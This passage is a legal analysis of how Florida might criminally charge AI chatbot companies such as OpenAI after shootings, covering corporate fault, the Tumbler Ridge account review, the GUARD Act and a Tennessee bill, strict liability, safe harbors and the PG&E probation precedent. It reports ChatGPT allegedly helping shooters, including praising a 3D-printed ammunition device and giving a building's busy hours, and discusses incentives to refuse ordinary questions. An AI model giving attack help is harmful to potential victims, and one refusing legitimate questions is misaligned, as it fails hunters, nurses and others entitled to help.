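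The state therefore has to look for fault in people's decisions. Under Florida's employee rule, it would need someone whose job covered the decision and who had the mental state required for the crime charged. If an engineer learned that a filter was stopping advice on attacks, then switched it off because users found the refusals annoying, that would be good evidence of recklessness. The engineer's authority over the filter would tie the decision to the company. The case would be much weaker if the engineer had only designed a filter that sometimes failed.

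Senior managers are most exposed to liability over safety testing. Florida alleges in its civil suit that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. He would clearly count as a high managerial agent under the Model Penal Code, but prosecutors would need to know what staff warned him about. A general complaint that testing was rushed is weaker evidence than a test result showing that the model helped people plan shootings.

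Prosecutors could use OpenAI's 2023 public warning about GPT-4 as evidence against the company, but punishing companies for such candor could lead them to write less down.

Pooling employees' knowledge could help the state prove that OpenAI understood the general danger. One team might know that ChatGPT loses track of warning signs over long conversations, another that it answers detailed questions about guns, and another that violent people use it. But pooling cannot produce knowledge of Ikner's plan if no employee knew any part of it. The instruction in *Bank of New England* counted what employees knew, which would not include messages on a server that no employee had read.

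An ignored alert would be stronger evidence than any of these, because it concerns a particular user at a particular time and somebody had a chance to act on it.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before Tumbler Ridge

The clearest known example is OpenAI's review of an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI confirmed that its automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it, partly to decide whether to tell the police. The company banned the account in June 2025 but did not report it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning." It said it would have referred the account under its newer rules.

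Accounts differ on how alarmed the staff were. Fortune cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. According to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026), plaintiffs in the lawsuits over the shooting claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting Canadian authorities.

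The plaintiffs have also given somewhat different accounts of who rejected that advice. Jones and Jones reported for Reuters that the suits filed in April blamed Altman and other leaders. Later complaints allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended calling the police, but the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled it. They also allege that Altman and the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, approve decisions on police referrals, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). These accounts may be compatible, but a criminal court would need to know who made the decision and what that person had been told.

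If the plaintiffs are right, this is much better evidence of a company's state of mind than anything public about the Florida State shooting. Assessing threats was the reviewers' job, so under the usual employee rule their knowledge would count as OpenAI's. The reviewers themselves would not be at fault, since they allegedly gave the right advice. A manager who understood that advice and rejected it to protect the company's image would have consciously risked other people's lives, and would be much more culpable than one who honestly but wrongly thought the threat was too remote.

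The evidence would still fall short of intent. It is also unclear what crime the silence would be without a legal duty to warn the police. The civil plaintiffs have the same problem. One of them, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, has argued that OpenAI had a duty like a psychotherapist's duty to protect people a patient threatens. OpenAI replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, McIntyre reported. The company has asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 suits.

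A prosecutor might instead focus on what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), *Mother Jones* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the chatbot had called a 3D-printed ammunition device she made "super cute" and suggested how to make it work better. But after the ban she opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. If ChatGPT gave the advice there, the prosecutor would have to combine answers that no employee saw with what employees had learned from a different account. OpenAI would say that nobody at the company ever connected the two. Pooled knowledge is an answer to that defense, but Florida has yet to adopt it.

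The timing may soon be clearer, because on 3 December 2026 the judge ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December. Conversations about weapons and explosives, which probably matter most for this question, will stay sealed for now.

The Tumbler Ridge review took place about two months after the Florida State shooting, so it cannot show what OpenAI knew before that shooting. It is more relevant to the 2026 killings in Tampa.

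### Are a chatbot's answers the company's acts?

The hardest case for the law is a harmful answer that nobody at the company wanted or foresaw. Some legal scholars would hold the company responsible as a whole. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that new forms of corporate liability could cover a company that builds a product useful to criminals, even if none of its leaders intends a crime. It draws on "systems intentionality", an Australian idea developed by the law professor Elise Bant, which infers a company's state of mind from the systems it runs. If a developer releases an AI agent without safety features, a court could infer that the company intended to leave them out. The article acknowledges that this would require changes to criminal law.

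The best argument for this approach is that the alternative often lets the company off and leaves an employee to take the blame. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and charged the human safety driver instead. The driver was the easiest person to charge under criminal law, but had far less influence over the car's design than Uber did. With a chatbot, there may be no equivalent of the safety driver to charge.

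However, a developer's intentions are hard to infer from a model's answers. If a bank has a procedure of ignoring large withdrawals, somebody wrote or tolerated it, but no one at OpenAI wrote the answer that told Ikner when the student union was busy. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the models sometimes answer them anyway, so such an answer may show only that a safeguard failed. Systems intentionality therefore works much better against a company that released a chatbot with no safeguards, or kept one running after tests showed that the safeguards didn't work.

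The opposing view is that criminal law should punish companies only for human fault. A conviction assigns blame, and it makes little sense to blame a company that tested its product carefully, responded to warnings and still missed something. *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025), a paper on false environmental claims written by AI, notes that some jurisdictions use strict liability when there is no guilty officer, but that criminal law has traditionally resisted strict liability for fraud. The objection seems at least as strong for murder, which carries a greater stigma.

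The most serious problem with requiring human fault is that it can reward companies for staying ignorant. OpenAI's employees knew about Van Rootselaar because the company had people reviewing flagged accounts. A rival with no reviewers would have known nothing and been harder to convict. The "flagrant indifference" standard from *Bank of New England* reduces this problem, because a decision not to look can itself be a human fault. The standard would not cover a company that looked reasonably hard and missed the danger, but such a company is a poor target for a criminal conviction.

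The two sides are closer than they appear, because an act and a state of mind are separate parts of a crime. Florida could treat a chatbot's answer as the company's act, which is reasonable when the company built the chatbot, runs it and sells access to it. The state could still require prosecutors to prove the company's state of mind from human decisions about design, testing, warnings and alerts. Prosecutors could then charge a company even though no person typed the answer, but companies would not be convicted for every bad answer.

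It would not settle cases that involve several companies, which England has not settled even for civil claims. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which gives guidance on how English law applies to new technology, left open who is responsible when several AI systems in a supply chain contribute to harm. Uthmeier's "practical control" test could cover both the developer of a model and the firm that puts it in an app. If the developer knew from testing that the model gave dangerous advice and never told the app's maker, the chatbot's answer might be the act of both companies, but only the developer would have had the guilty knowledge.

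## How other chatbot bills define the crime: the GUARD Act and Tennessee

When Uthmeier spoke in Tampa, legislators elsewhere had already written at least two bills making it a crime to build or offer certain chatbots. The federal GUARD Act would punish a company that offers a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it pushes minors toward violence or suicide. A Tennessee bill would have made it a felony to train AI either to support a killing or to act as somebody's friend. Neither had created a crime by early December 2026, but unlike Florida's plan, both specified what a company would have to know.

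### What the two bills would punish

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act with other senators on 28 October 2025. Most of the bill is about checking users' ages and keeping minors away from AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a friendship or romance. It would also create two federal crimes, one about sexual material and one about violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote both, and the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) prints the two versions.

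Tennessee state senator Becky Massey filed *Senate Bill 1493* (Tennessee General Assembly, 2026) on 18 December 2025. The bill lists eight things that nobody may knowingly train AI to do. The table compares the bills' provisions on violence and suicide.

| | GUARD Act, October 2025 | GUARD Act, May 2026 | Tennessee bill as filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, self-injury or imminent violence | Offering the public a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to commit suicide, self-injury, imminent unlawful violence or homicide | Training AI to encourage or support suicide or criminal homicide |
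| Who is liable | Designers, developers and anyone who makes the chatbot available | Anyone who makes the chatbot publicly available | Any person, company, nonprofit or other business that trains the AI |
| Mental element | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Knowledge |
| Criminal penalty | Fine of up to $100,000 per offense | Fine of up to $250,000 per offense | Class A felony, which means 15 to 60 years in prison for an individual |

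### The GUARD Act

Under the GUARD Act, prosecutors would have to show that the company knew, or recklessly ignored, that its chatbot solicits minors to commit violence. They would not have to show that it knew about a particular user or that anyone got hurt. The company would commit the crime itself by offering the chatbot, so the bill avoids the difficulty of treating OpenAI as a principal to murder.

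The committee's changes narrowed the crimes. In the original version, the sexual offense covered a chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting minors. Every general-purpose chatbot poses some such risk and every developer knows it, so limiting the offense to "knowing" conduct would have protected almost no developers. The committee removed "poses a risk", but the U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026), in a draft dated 28 April, kept it.

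The committee also dropped designers and developers from the criminal provisions. A firm that trains a model and sells it only to app makers might therefore avoid criminal liability, even if it knew more than anyone about the model's faults. Florida's "practical control" test would cover that firm.

The GUARD Act does not specify how often a chatbot must misbehave for a crime to occur. A chatbot that urges a child to hurt someone in one of ten million conversations has arguably "solicited" violence, but a court might require a pattern. It is also unclear what counts as one offense. If the offense is releasing the chatbot, the maximum fine is $250,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI, but if each conversation with a child counts separately, the total could be very large. The Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* calls the criminal standard vague, which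 seems fair on these two points.

The May 2026 version of the GUARD Act would not cover the Florida State University shooting. Ikner was 20, and in the published excerpts ChatGPT answered his questions but did not urge him to attack anyone. Uthmeier could not prosecute under the act in any case, because it would leave the crimes to federal prosecutors. It would let state attorneys general sue over its rules on age checks, disclosures and companions.

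The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously (The Record, *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*) on 30 April 2026 (PolicySoup, *S. 3062 (119th)*). It reported its rewritten text on 11 May. An undated campaign page by supporters lists the bill as pending on the Senate floor (VoterVoice, *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*). There are no reports of a floor vote.

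### Tennessee's felony

Tennessee's bill required knowledge, a higher standard than the GUARD Act's recklessness, but how much that protects a company depends on what the law forbids. The clause against training AI to support murder would, on the most natural reading, apply to almost no one, because no ordinary developer knowingly does that. The same bill made it a felony to train AI to provide emotional support, act as a companion, or simulate a human being in "appearance, voice, or other mannerisms." Developers do those things on purpose, and a prosecutor could use their advertisements to prove it.

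The National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) objected that the bill would criminalize mainstream features of nearly every major chatbot. The criticism is right, because a company that taught its chatbot to comfort a widower would have faced the same grade of felony as one that taught it to encourage killing.

The bill's exemptions might not have protected developers either. They excluded customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants from the definition of "artificial intelligence chatbot". But the crime was training "artificial intelligence", a much wider term that covered chatbots and other software. The developer of an airline's booking assistant with a human-sounding voice could still have committed a felony, even though the assistant was not a "chatbot" under the bill.

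The bill covered companies that supply models to others, because it defined "training" to include developing a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, if the developer knew that someone would use it to teach the AI. Victims could also sue for their actual losses or a flat $150,000, and a judge could order the company to shut down the system until it was retrained.

None of this became law. On 23 April 2026 the Tennessee Senate replaced the felony with an advisory council to study AI safety, according to LegiList's *SB 1493*. The House then gave the study to an existing body, the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR). FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* lists the House vote as 88 to 0 and the Senate vote to accept the change as 26 to 4. The governor signed the study bill on 22 May.

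TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) describes the felony dropped from Tennessee's bill as knowingly training an AI "in such a way as might cause" certain harms. This is much broader than the bill's text, which covered knowingly training an AI *to* cause them. TACIR's wording would have covered a developer who knew only that training could go wrong. If the commission studying the bill can read it this broadly, a jury might too.

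The commission plans to interview prosecutors, AI companies and mental health experts, and its report is due by 31 January 2027. Florida's legislators could read it before their session in March. Tennessee did pass one chatbot law in 2026, which bans chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals. That law resembles the medical part of Uthmeier's plan more than the part about violent crime.

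### Four ways to write the Florida offense

Suppose Florida's drafters followed the GUARD Act in making the crime the company's own, and started with this sentence: "A company commits an offense if a chatbot it offers in Florida gives a user specific help with killing or seriously injuring someone, and the user then commits or attempts that crime." They could stop there, which would be strict liability, or add one of three conditions:

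- the company intended the chatbot to help with such crimes (intent);
- the company knew that the user was planning such a crime (knowledge);
- the company consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustified risk that the chatbot would give such help (recklessness).

On the morning of the Florida State shooting, ChatGPT answered Ikner's questions about guns, publicity and the student union's busiest hours. Each version of the offense would apply differently to those answers.

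With an intent requirement, prosecutors would have to prove that someone whose intent counts as OpenAI's wanted ChatGPT to help people commit violence. They would need evidence such as an internal message welcoming such use, or advertising aimed at violent customers. OpenAI would respond that it trains ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests and that nearly everyone uses it for other things, and it would almost certainly win. This version would catch hardly any innocent conduct. It might still be useful against somebody who builds a chatbot for criminals, and if Florida extended it to fraud, it would cover a program sold to scammers to write their scripts.

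The knowledge version requires proof that someone at OpenAI knew what Ikner was planning while ChatGPT was still answering him. The best evidence would be a safety alert about his account and a record showing that an employee had opened and understood it. No such alert has become public. OpenAI would argue that nobody read Ikner's messages and that, in any case, he never stated his plan outright. The main risk of error is hindsight. An employee who let a user keep asking about a massacre, believing he was a novelist, would be innocent, but if the user turned out to be a gunman, jurors might find it hard to believe that the employee had not known.

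The result could change if the drafters moved the word "knew" so that the company only had to know that its chatbot sometimes gives such help, which is closer to the GUARD Act's approach. Prosecutors could then use OpenAI's 2023 warning about GPT-4 to prove a good part of their case. Both versions require knowledge, but OpenAI might well be convicted under this one and would probably be acquitted under the other. Florida's drafters should therefore decide what a company must know before they argue about whether recklessness is enough.

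A recklessness standard best fits what Uthmeier says he is looking for. Prosecutors would have to show that people at OpenAI recognized a serious risk that ChatGPT would help plan attacks and kept it running without precautions a responsible company would have taken. The most useful evidence would be tests in which the model helped simulated attackers, reports of earlier incidents, or a proposed fix that a manager rejected because it would annoy users.

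OpenAI would reply that the risk was small, that it had safeguards and kept improving them, and that ChatGPT's benefits justified the remaining risk. The size of the risk depends on whether the jury considers one user or all of them. Suppose one user in 100 million will use a chatbot to plan a killing in a given year. The risk from any one user is negligible, but a company with 500 million users should expect about five killings that year. A jury would probably acquit if it considered only one user, but it might convict any large AI company if it considered the whole business. The statute should specify whether the jury must consider the risk from a single user or from all users combined.

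The drafters could instead borrow "culpable negligence" from Florida's manslaughter law. The state's standard jury instruction defines it as consciously following a course of conduct that the defendant must have known, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. This could help prosecutors reach a company that never noticed the danger, but they would still have to show that such harm was likely, and a conversation with a chatbot hardly ever leads to a death. Florida's courts already know the standard, but it would not solve the counting problem.

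Either standard could mistakenly cover a careful company. A developer that tests thoroughly will find failures it cannot completely remove, and its records will show that it knew about them when it released the model. A small firm that built an app on the model and read those records would also know about them.

Under strict liability, prosecutors would need little more than the chat logs and proof of the shooting. OpenAI could still argue that ChatGPT's answers were too ordinary to count as "specific help", or that they made no difference to the shooting. But its testing, its safeguards and its ignorance of Ikner would be irrelevant to guilt. CBS News described the September plan as saying that a company that owns, controls or distributes a product that participates in a crime "is liable", which, read literally, is strict liability. But Uthmeier's office had not yet said what mental state,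 if any, it wanted the law to require.

Strict liability would also cover even innocent conduct. A student who wants to hand out flyers might ask a chatbot when the union is busiest. A gunman who asked the same question would get the same answer, and the company could not tell the two apart, however careful it was. The university itself could be guilty if it ran a chatbot that gave visitors the building's busy hours, at least if the law treated the university as a company.

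### Can a serious crime have no mental element?

The U.S. Constitution does not generally forbid strict criminal liability. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, not that he meant to break the food law.

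Courts are much more reluctant to accept strict liability when the penalty is severe. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man took old bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap, thinking the government had abandoned them. The statute did not clearly require a guilty mind, but the Court required one because theft always had. *Staples v. United States* (1994) did much the same for a gun law that carried up to ten years in prison. Both decisions interpret federal statutes, so they would not stop a state legislature from explicitly imposing strict liability.

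Florida's Supreme Court has taken a similar approach. In *State v. Giorgetti* (2004), it read a knowledge requirement into a law that punished sex offenders for failing to report a change of address. But in *State v. Adkins* (2012), it upheld a drug law that doesn't require the state to prove defendants knew the substance was illegal, even though selling some of those drugs can bring 15 years in prison. The Legislature had expressly removed that requirement but let defendants raise their ignorance as a defense. So if a chatbot bill didn't say what a defendant must have known or intended, a Florida court might well add such a requirement, and the Legislature would have to rule it out expressly if it wanted strict liability.

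One of two firmer constitutional limits comes from *Lambert v. California* (1957), in which the Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction for failing to register with the police as a felon because she had no reason to know of the duty. The case would not help OpenAI much, since a large company could hardly claim not to know about a law its lobbyists had fought.

The other limit comes from *Smith v. California* (1959), which struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers guilty of possessing an obscene book even if they did not know what was in it. The Court reasoned that booksellers would stock only the books they had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books along with the obscene ones. If chatbot answers are protected speech, which is a separate dispute, a strict liability law would face a very similar objection.

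Even where strict liability is constitutional, it is a poor fit for this offense because of the stigma of a conviction for taking part in a murder. If Florida wants strict liability, it would do better to create a minor regulatory offense with modest fines and a name that doesn't mention murder.

### Refusing too much and reporting too much

Critics of the GUARD Act worry about what companies would do to avoid prosecution. The EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that the bill's child-safety message hides "a sprawling surveillance and censorship regime." Much of that objection concerns age checks, but companies would have a similar incentive to avoid prosecution under Florida's plan. A company earns almost nothing from any one answer and could face a criminal trial over it, so the safest policy is to refuse any question that sounds dangerous, including questions from hunters about a safety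 catch, from nurses about lethal doses and from crime novelists.

The same incentive applies to calling the police. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Software that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags only one innocent user in 1,000 would still flag about 100,000 innocent people, more than 1,000 for every attacker it caught. Human reviewers could clear most of them. But a reviewer whose employer could be prosecuted for missing a killer, and faces no penalty for a false report, will report doubtful cases to the police.

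Supporters of liability have a decent reply to the concern that chatbots would refuse legitimate questions. OpenAI says in its defense that Ikner could have found ChatGPT's answers in public sources. If so, a hunter whom ChatGPT refuses could find the same information there in a few minutes. Companies already refuse some requests and report some users without any threat of prosecution. Under a recklessness standard, a company would not be guilty for answering an ordinary question about guns, because that risk is easy to justify.

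The reply is weaker for someone who asks about suicide because a friend is in danger, since a refusal could do harm. It is weaker still for reporting, because a false report can send armed officers to an innocent person's home. To reduce the problem, the Legislature could state that failing to report a user is not participation in a crime, and could cover only help that a chatbot gives after the conversation has revealed a violent plan. Without those limits, most of the criticism of strict liability would be justified.

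### Protecting companies that test

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it takes certain steps. Neither the GUARD Act's crimes nor Tennessee's felony had one. A Florida safe harbor could protect a company from conviction if it tested its chatbot against a recognized standard, fixed the serious failures and kept watching for new ones. The protection would have to end if employees learned of a specific danger and ignored it.

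A safe harbor would help with the recklessness version's worst flaw, which is that companies have a reason to test less because their test records are mainly evidence against them. With a safe harbor, those records would also be part of their defense. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) prefers industry standards and targeted safeguards to bans and content restrictions. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns of a patchwork of rules. A shared testing standard would help companies comply with several states' laws at once.

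Choosing a meaningful test is difficult. A chatbot could refuse every dangerous question on a fixed list and still help someone who, like Ikner, spread his questions over a morning. A useful test would have to simulate long conversations and change often enough that companies could not train their models to pass it. It would also have to keep up with new versions of the models. Major developers release updates at least every few months, according to TACIR, but Florida's Legislature normally meets once a year, so the statute would probably have to let an agency or an outside body update the standard.

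Other bills have used milder versions. Quinlan reported for StateScoop on a Tennessee safety bill, apparently the failed SB 2171, that would have let state officials accept compliance with a comparable federal standard for reporting incidents if Congress passed one. The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 659* (2026), a civil bill on companion chatbots, proposed giving a company 30 days to fix a suspected violation before the attorney general could sue. That grace period suits violations a company can correct, such as a missing warning label, but not a shooting.

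Florida could also treat compliance as evidence that a company was not reckless, but not as a complete defense. A jury could then acquit a company that had tested its chatbot seriously, and still convict one that passed the official test while its own staff were warning that the chatbot helped people plan attacks. This would give companies less certainty than full immunity, but they would have much less to gain from a weak test.

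## Punishing a company that cannot be jailed: Pacific Gas and Electric

If a jury ever convicts a chatbot company, a judge will have to choose a punishment for a defendant that can't go to prison. Federal judges in California spent five years on this problem with Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the state's largest utility. A jury convicted it after a gas explosion that killed eight people, and while on probation it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over a wildfire. PG&E went through some version of every penalty Uthmeier has proposed except suspension, which is hardly an option for a company that supplies electricity.

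### The San Bruno conviction

In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes (Dalton, 2022, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*). In August 2016 a federal jury found the company guilty of six felonies and acquitted it of six other charges. Five of the convictions were for willfully breaking pipeline safety rules. According to *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, the evidence showed that PG&E knew its records on larger pipelines were inaccurate or incomplete and didn't fix them. The sixth conviction was for obstructing the accident investigation. PG&E had given investigators a policy on pipeline defects, then tried to withdraw it, claiming it was an unapproved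 draft.

In January 2017 Judge Thelton Henderson gave PG&E the maximum fine, $3 million, and the maximum probation, five years. He also ordered the company to accept a monitor, run advertisements publicizing its crimes, and perform 10,000 hours of community service, 2,000 of them by "high level" employees. That last requirement was the closest the sentence came to punishing managers personally.

Prosecutors had originally sought $562 million under the Alternative Fines Act, a federal law that allows a fine of twice the gain or loss from a crime, KQED reported. The allegations supporting that fine were no longer part of the case by sentencing. San Bruno's mayor called the $3 million fine "pocket change", though he was happy with the other conditions.

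### What the monitor could inspect and order

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order* (2017) let the monitor read any document that wasn't legally privileged, question employees, visit sites, test the safety program and sit in on risk and compliance meetings. PG&E paid for all of it. The order also listed 15 things for the monitor to check, most of which came from earlier decisions by state regulators or federal accident investigators. One was whether PG&E had strength-tested at least 500 miles of pipeline in 2017 and 2018.

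The monitor could recommend changes but not impose them. PG&E had 30 days to object to a recommendation and 120 days to start adopting it. An objection led to up to 45 days of negotiation, then a written opinion from federal prosecutors. If either side was still unhappy, it could ask the judge for help. PG&E did not have to act on a recommendation while it was in dispute. The monitor also could not overrule the state's utility regulator.

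The biggest limitation was that Henderson's order covered gas pipelines, because one had exploded, but the deaths that followed came from fires started by power lines. By the end of probation, the monitor was also reporting on tree-cutting near those lines.

### The Camp Fire and the size of the fines

In 2018 PG&E's equipment started the Camp Fire, which destroyed almost 14,000 homes in the Paradise area and killed 85 people. The company agreed in March 2020 to plead guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire, and entered the pleas that June. It paid the maximum fine of $3.48 million, plus $500,000 for the investigation, and promised up to $15 million for local water supplies, according to KQED. The fine was about $41,000 per manslaughter count.

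PG&E paid far more outside the criminal courts. State regulators fined it $1.6 billion over San Bruno (Insurance Journal, 2017). They imposed another $2.137 billion for the 2017 and 2018 wildfires, which still needed a bankruptcy judge's approval when Kachelein (2020) described it in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Bankruptcy Case*. The company's bankruptcy settlements set aside $13.5 billion for wildfire victims. The table compares these sums with PG&E's 2020 revenue of about $18.5 billion (PG&E, *2021 Annual Report*, 2022).

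| Payment | Amount | Share of 2020 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine, San Bruno | $3 million | 0.02% |
| Regulators' fine, San Bruno | $1.6 billion | 9% |
| Criminal fine, Camp Fire | $3.48 million | 0.02% |
| Regulators' penalty, 2017 and 2018 fires | $2.137 billion | 12% |
| Settlement for wildfire victims | $13.5 billion | 73% |

In 2020, PG&E took in enough money to pay the Camp Fire fine about every hour and 40 minutes. There was still some doubt about whose money would pay it, and PG&E had to announce that the fine and costs would come from income on money set aside for other claimants and would not reduce the fund for victims.

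### The judge's verdict on probation

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022), Judge William Alsup, who supervised the later part of the probation, wrote that the court had "tried hard to rehabilitate PG&E" but that he "must acknowledge failure." While on probation, the company started at least 31 wildfires, which burned 23,956 structures and killed 113 people, a record Alsup called a "crime spree."

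Some things did improve during probation. At the start, PG&E had no program for switching off dangerous lines before a windstorm. After the 2017 fires, Alsup proposed ordering one, and PG&E resisted "mightily". He backed down but kept urging it, and the company later adopted a program of its own. In 2019, despite severe windstorms, none of its distribution lines, the local lines that serve customers, started a fire. But customers complained about the blackouts, and PG&E relaxed its criteria for shutting off power. In 2020, a tree fell on a live line in a windstorm and started a fire that killed four people.

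Alsup also made PG&E hire at least 30 tree inspectors of its own, and regretted not requiring more. In 2021, while the huge Dixie Fire was burning, the company changed its equipment settings to cut power faster when something disturbed a line. Alsup thought the new settings would have prevented that fire.

Alsup's assessment is damning, but it doesn't show how many fires PG&E would have caused without supervision. The company blamed climate change, drought and bark beetles. Alsup accepted that these made the fires worse, but replied that PG&E had still started them. It seems fairly clear that the useful changes were specific engineering measures that an outsider could check, and there is no sign that either criminal fine changed anything.

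PG&E's probation ended on schedule. Alsup noted that five years was probably the legal limit and that prosecutors had not asked for more. Dalton recounts that the state still awarded the company a safety certificate.

### Florida's limits on fines

Florida's standard fines are even smaller than PG&E's. The state's sentencing statutes cap fines at $15,000 for a life felony, $10,000 for a first- or second-degree felony and $5,000 for a third-degree felony, with no separate scale for companies.

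The general fines section also excludes capital felonies such as first-degree murder, presumably because the Legislature had in mind human murderers, for whom a fine would matter little. If a jury convicted OpenAI as a principal to the two Florida State murders, the court apparently could not fine it under that section. Another section allows a fine of up to $10,000 for a crime that injured or killed someone.

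For other crimes, the court can exceed the caps and fine a defendant double its gain or double the victim's financial loss. This could work well for fraud. If a company were guilty of helping scammers steal $2 million from retirees, the fine could reach $4 million. The rule works badly in a shooting case like Ikner's, because OpenAI earned next to nothing from his account. Prosecutors could argue that the gain includes whatever the company saved by testing too little, but they would have to prove that figure, which may be difficult, as the failed $562 million claim against PG&E suggests.

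A new law could set a higher fine. For aggravated white-collar crime, Florida already allows $500,000 or double the gain or loss, whichever is greater (Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 775.0844*). That is still trivial for a company the size of OpenAI, so a percentage of revenue would be more sensible. At 1% of revenue, PG&E's fine for the Camp Fire would have been about $185 million.

### Payments to victims

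Florida courts must already order convicted defendants to compensate victims unless there are "clear and compelling reasons" not to. Under the Florida Senate's *775.089 Restitution* (2025), an order in an injury case covers medical care, therapy and lost income, and funeral costs if the victim died. When a company owes the money, whoever controls its accounts must make the payments, and a judge can hold that person in contempt for refusing. Bankruptcy does not cancel the debt. This is an advantage over the California case, where Alsup wrote in 2022 that almost all the fires' survivors were still waiting for compensation.

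Restitution covers only losses that relate, at least indirectly, to the defendant's own offense. A Florida District Court of Appeal applied that rule in *Cochran v. State* (1999) and cut a restitution order from $29,860.97 to $1,089.30. A chatbot company would surely argue that the gunman caused the victims' losses and that its own offense, such as running an unsafe product, was separate. The state could reasonably respond that the rule covers losses related "directly or indirectly" to the company's offense.

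Restitution would add little to what victims can win in a civil suit, and a court would subtract it from any later civil award. The conviction itself may help them more because, under the same statute, a convicted defendant can't deny the essential facts of the crime when victims sue. Families who now have to prove that OpenAI was at fault could then rely on the jury's verdict for those facts.

### What a monitor of an AI company would need to see

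A monitor of OpenAI would need the equivalent of PG&E's pipeline records: test results for each model, including the failures, and a history of changes to its safety filters. The monitor would also need records of which accounts the company's systems flagged, what reviewers recommended and who made the final decision. Because the company's tests may miss serious failures, the monitor's staff should also be able to run their own long conversations with a model, preferably before its release. They should also be able to attend the meetings where managers decide whether to launch it.

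Some of this evidence is other people's private conversations. A monitor could start with flagged conversations after the company has removed names, and ask the judge for permission to see more. Otherwise, a Florida court's remedy for one crime could expose the medical questions and marital troubles of millions of people who had nothing to do with it.

PG&E's timetable would also be far too slow for an AI company. PG&E's monitor had 120 days to write a report after finishing its first review, and the company then had another 120 days to start making changes. An AI company might have replaced the model by then. A Florida monitor would need advance notice of new releases and a quick way to bring urgent problems to the judge, who could then delay a launch. This power would be narrower than the pause on new models that Uthmeier requested in the civil suit in September (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida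 attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

Deciding what the monitor should check is harder. PG&E's monitor had a list that regulators and accident investigators had spent years writing. Nobody has written one for chatbots that help with crimes, so a Florida judge would have to write much of it from scratch. A list written after a shooting might also be too narrow, as the gas-only order was, so that the monitor checked advice about guns while the company's software helped thieves clone voices.

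Florida should probably not copy the rule that sent disputes to prosecutors first, because in Florida the prosecutor could be the attorney general's office, which is also suing OpenAI. Sending disputes straight to the judge would be fairer.

### Suspending an online service in one state

Florida has statutes that exclude companies from the state, but they were not written for websites. The nearest model is in its racketeering law. The Florida Senate's *895.05 Civil remedies* (2026) lets a court revoke an out-of-state corporation's certificate to do business if its board or a managerial agent authorized or took part in racketeering. Revocation must also be in the public interest to prevent future crimes, and the court must protect "the rights of innocent persons". Uthmeier could borrow all of these rules, including the requirement that senior people be at fault.

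Revoking a company's certificate would do little by itself to a chatbot on a server in another state. Under the Florida Senate's *607.1502 Effect of failure to have a certificate of authority* (2023), the main consequence of lacking a certificate is that the corporation can't sue in Florida until it gets one. To stop the service, a court would need to order the company to cut off Floridians and punish it for contempt if it disobeyed.

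The obvious method is geographic blocking. A website can estimate a visitor's location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and refuse anyone who appears to be in Florida. The estimate often gets the state wrong, especially for phones and near borders, so some people in southern Georgia would lose the service and some in Jacksonville would keep it. People could also evade the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Requiring a phone's precise location would work better, but it would mean collecting more data about every user to punish the company.

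A sales ban would be easier to enforce. The court could forbid the company to sell subscriptions to people with Florida billing addresses or sign contracts with Florida businesses, and an auditor could check the payment records. The ban would punish the company by reducing its income, but it would do less to protect the public, because a would-be gunman could still use a free account.

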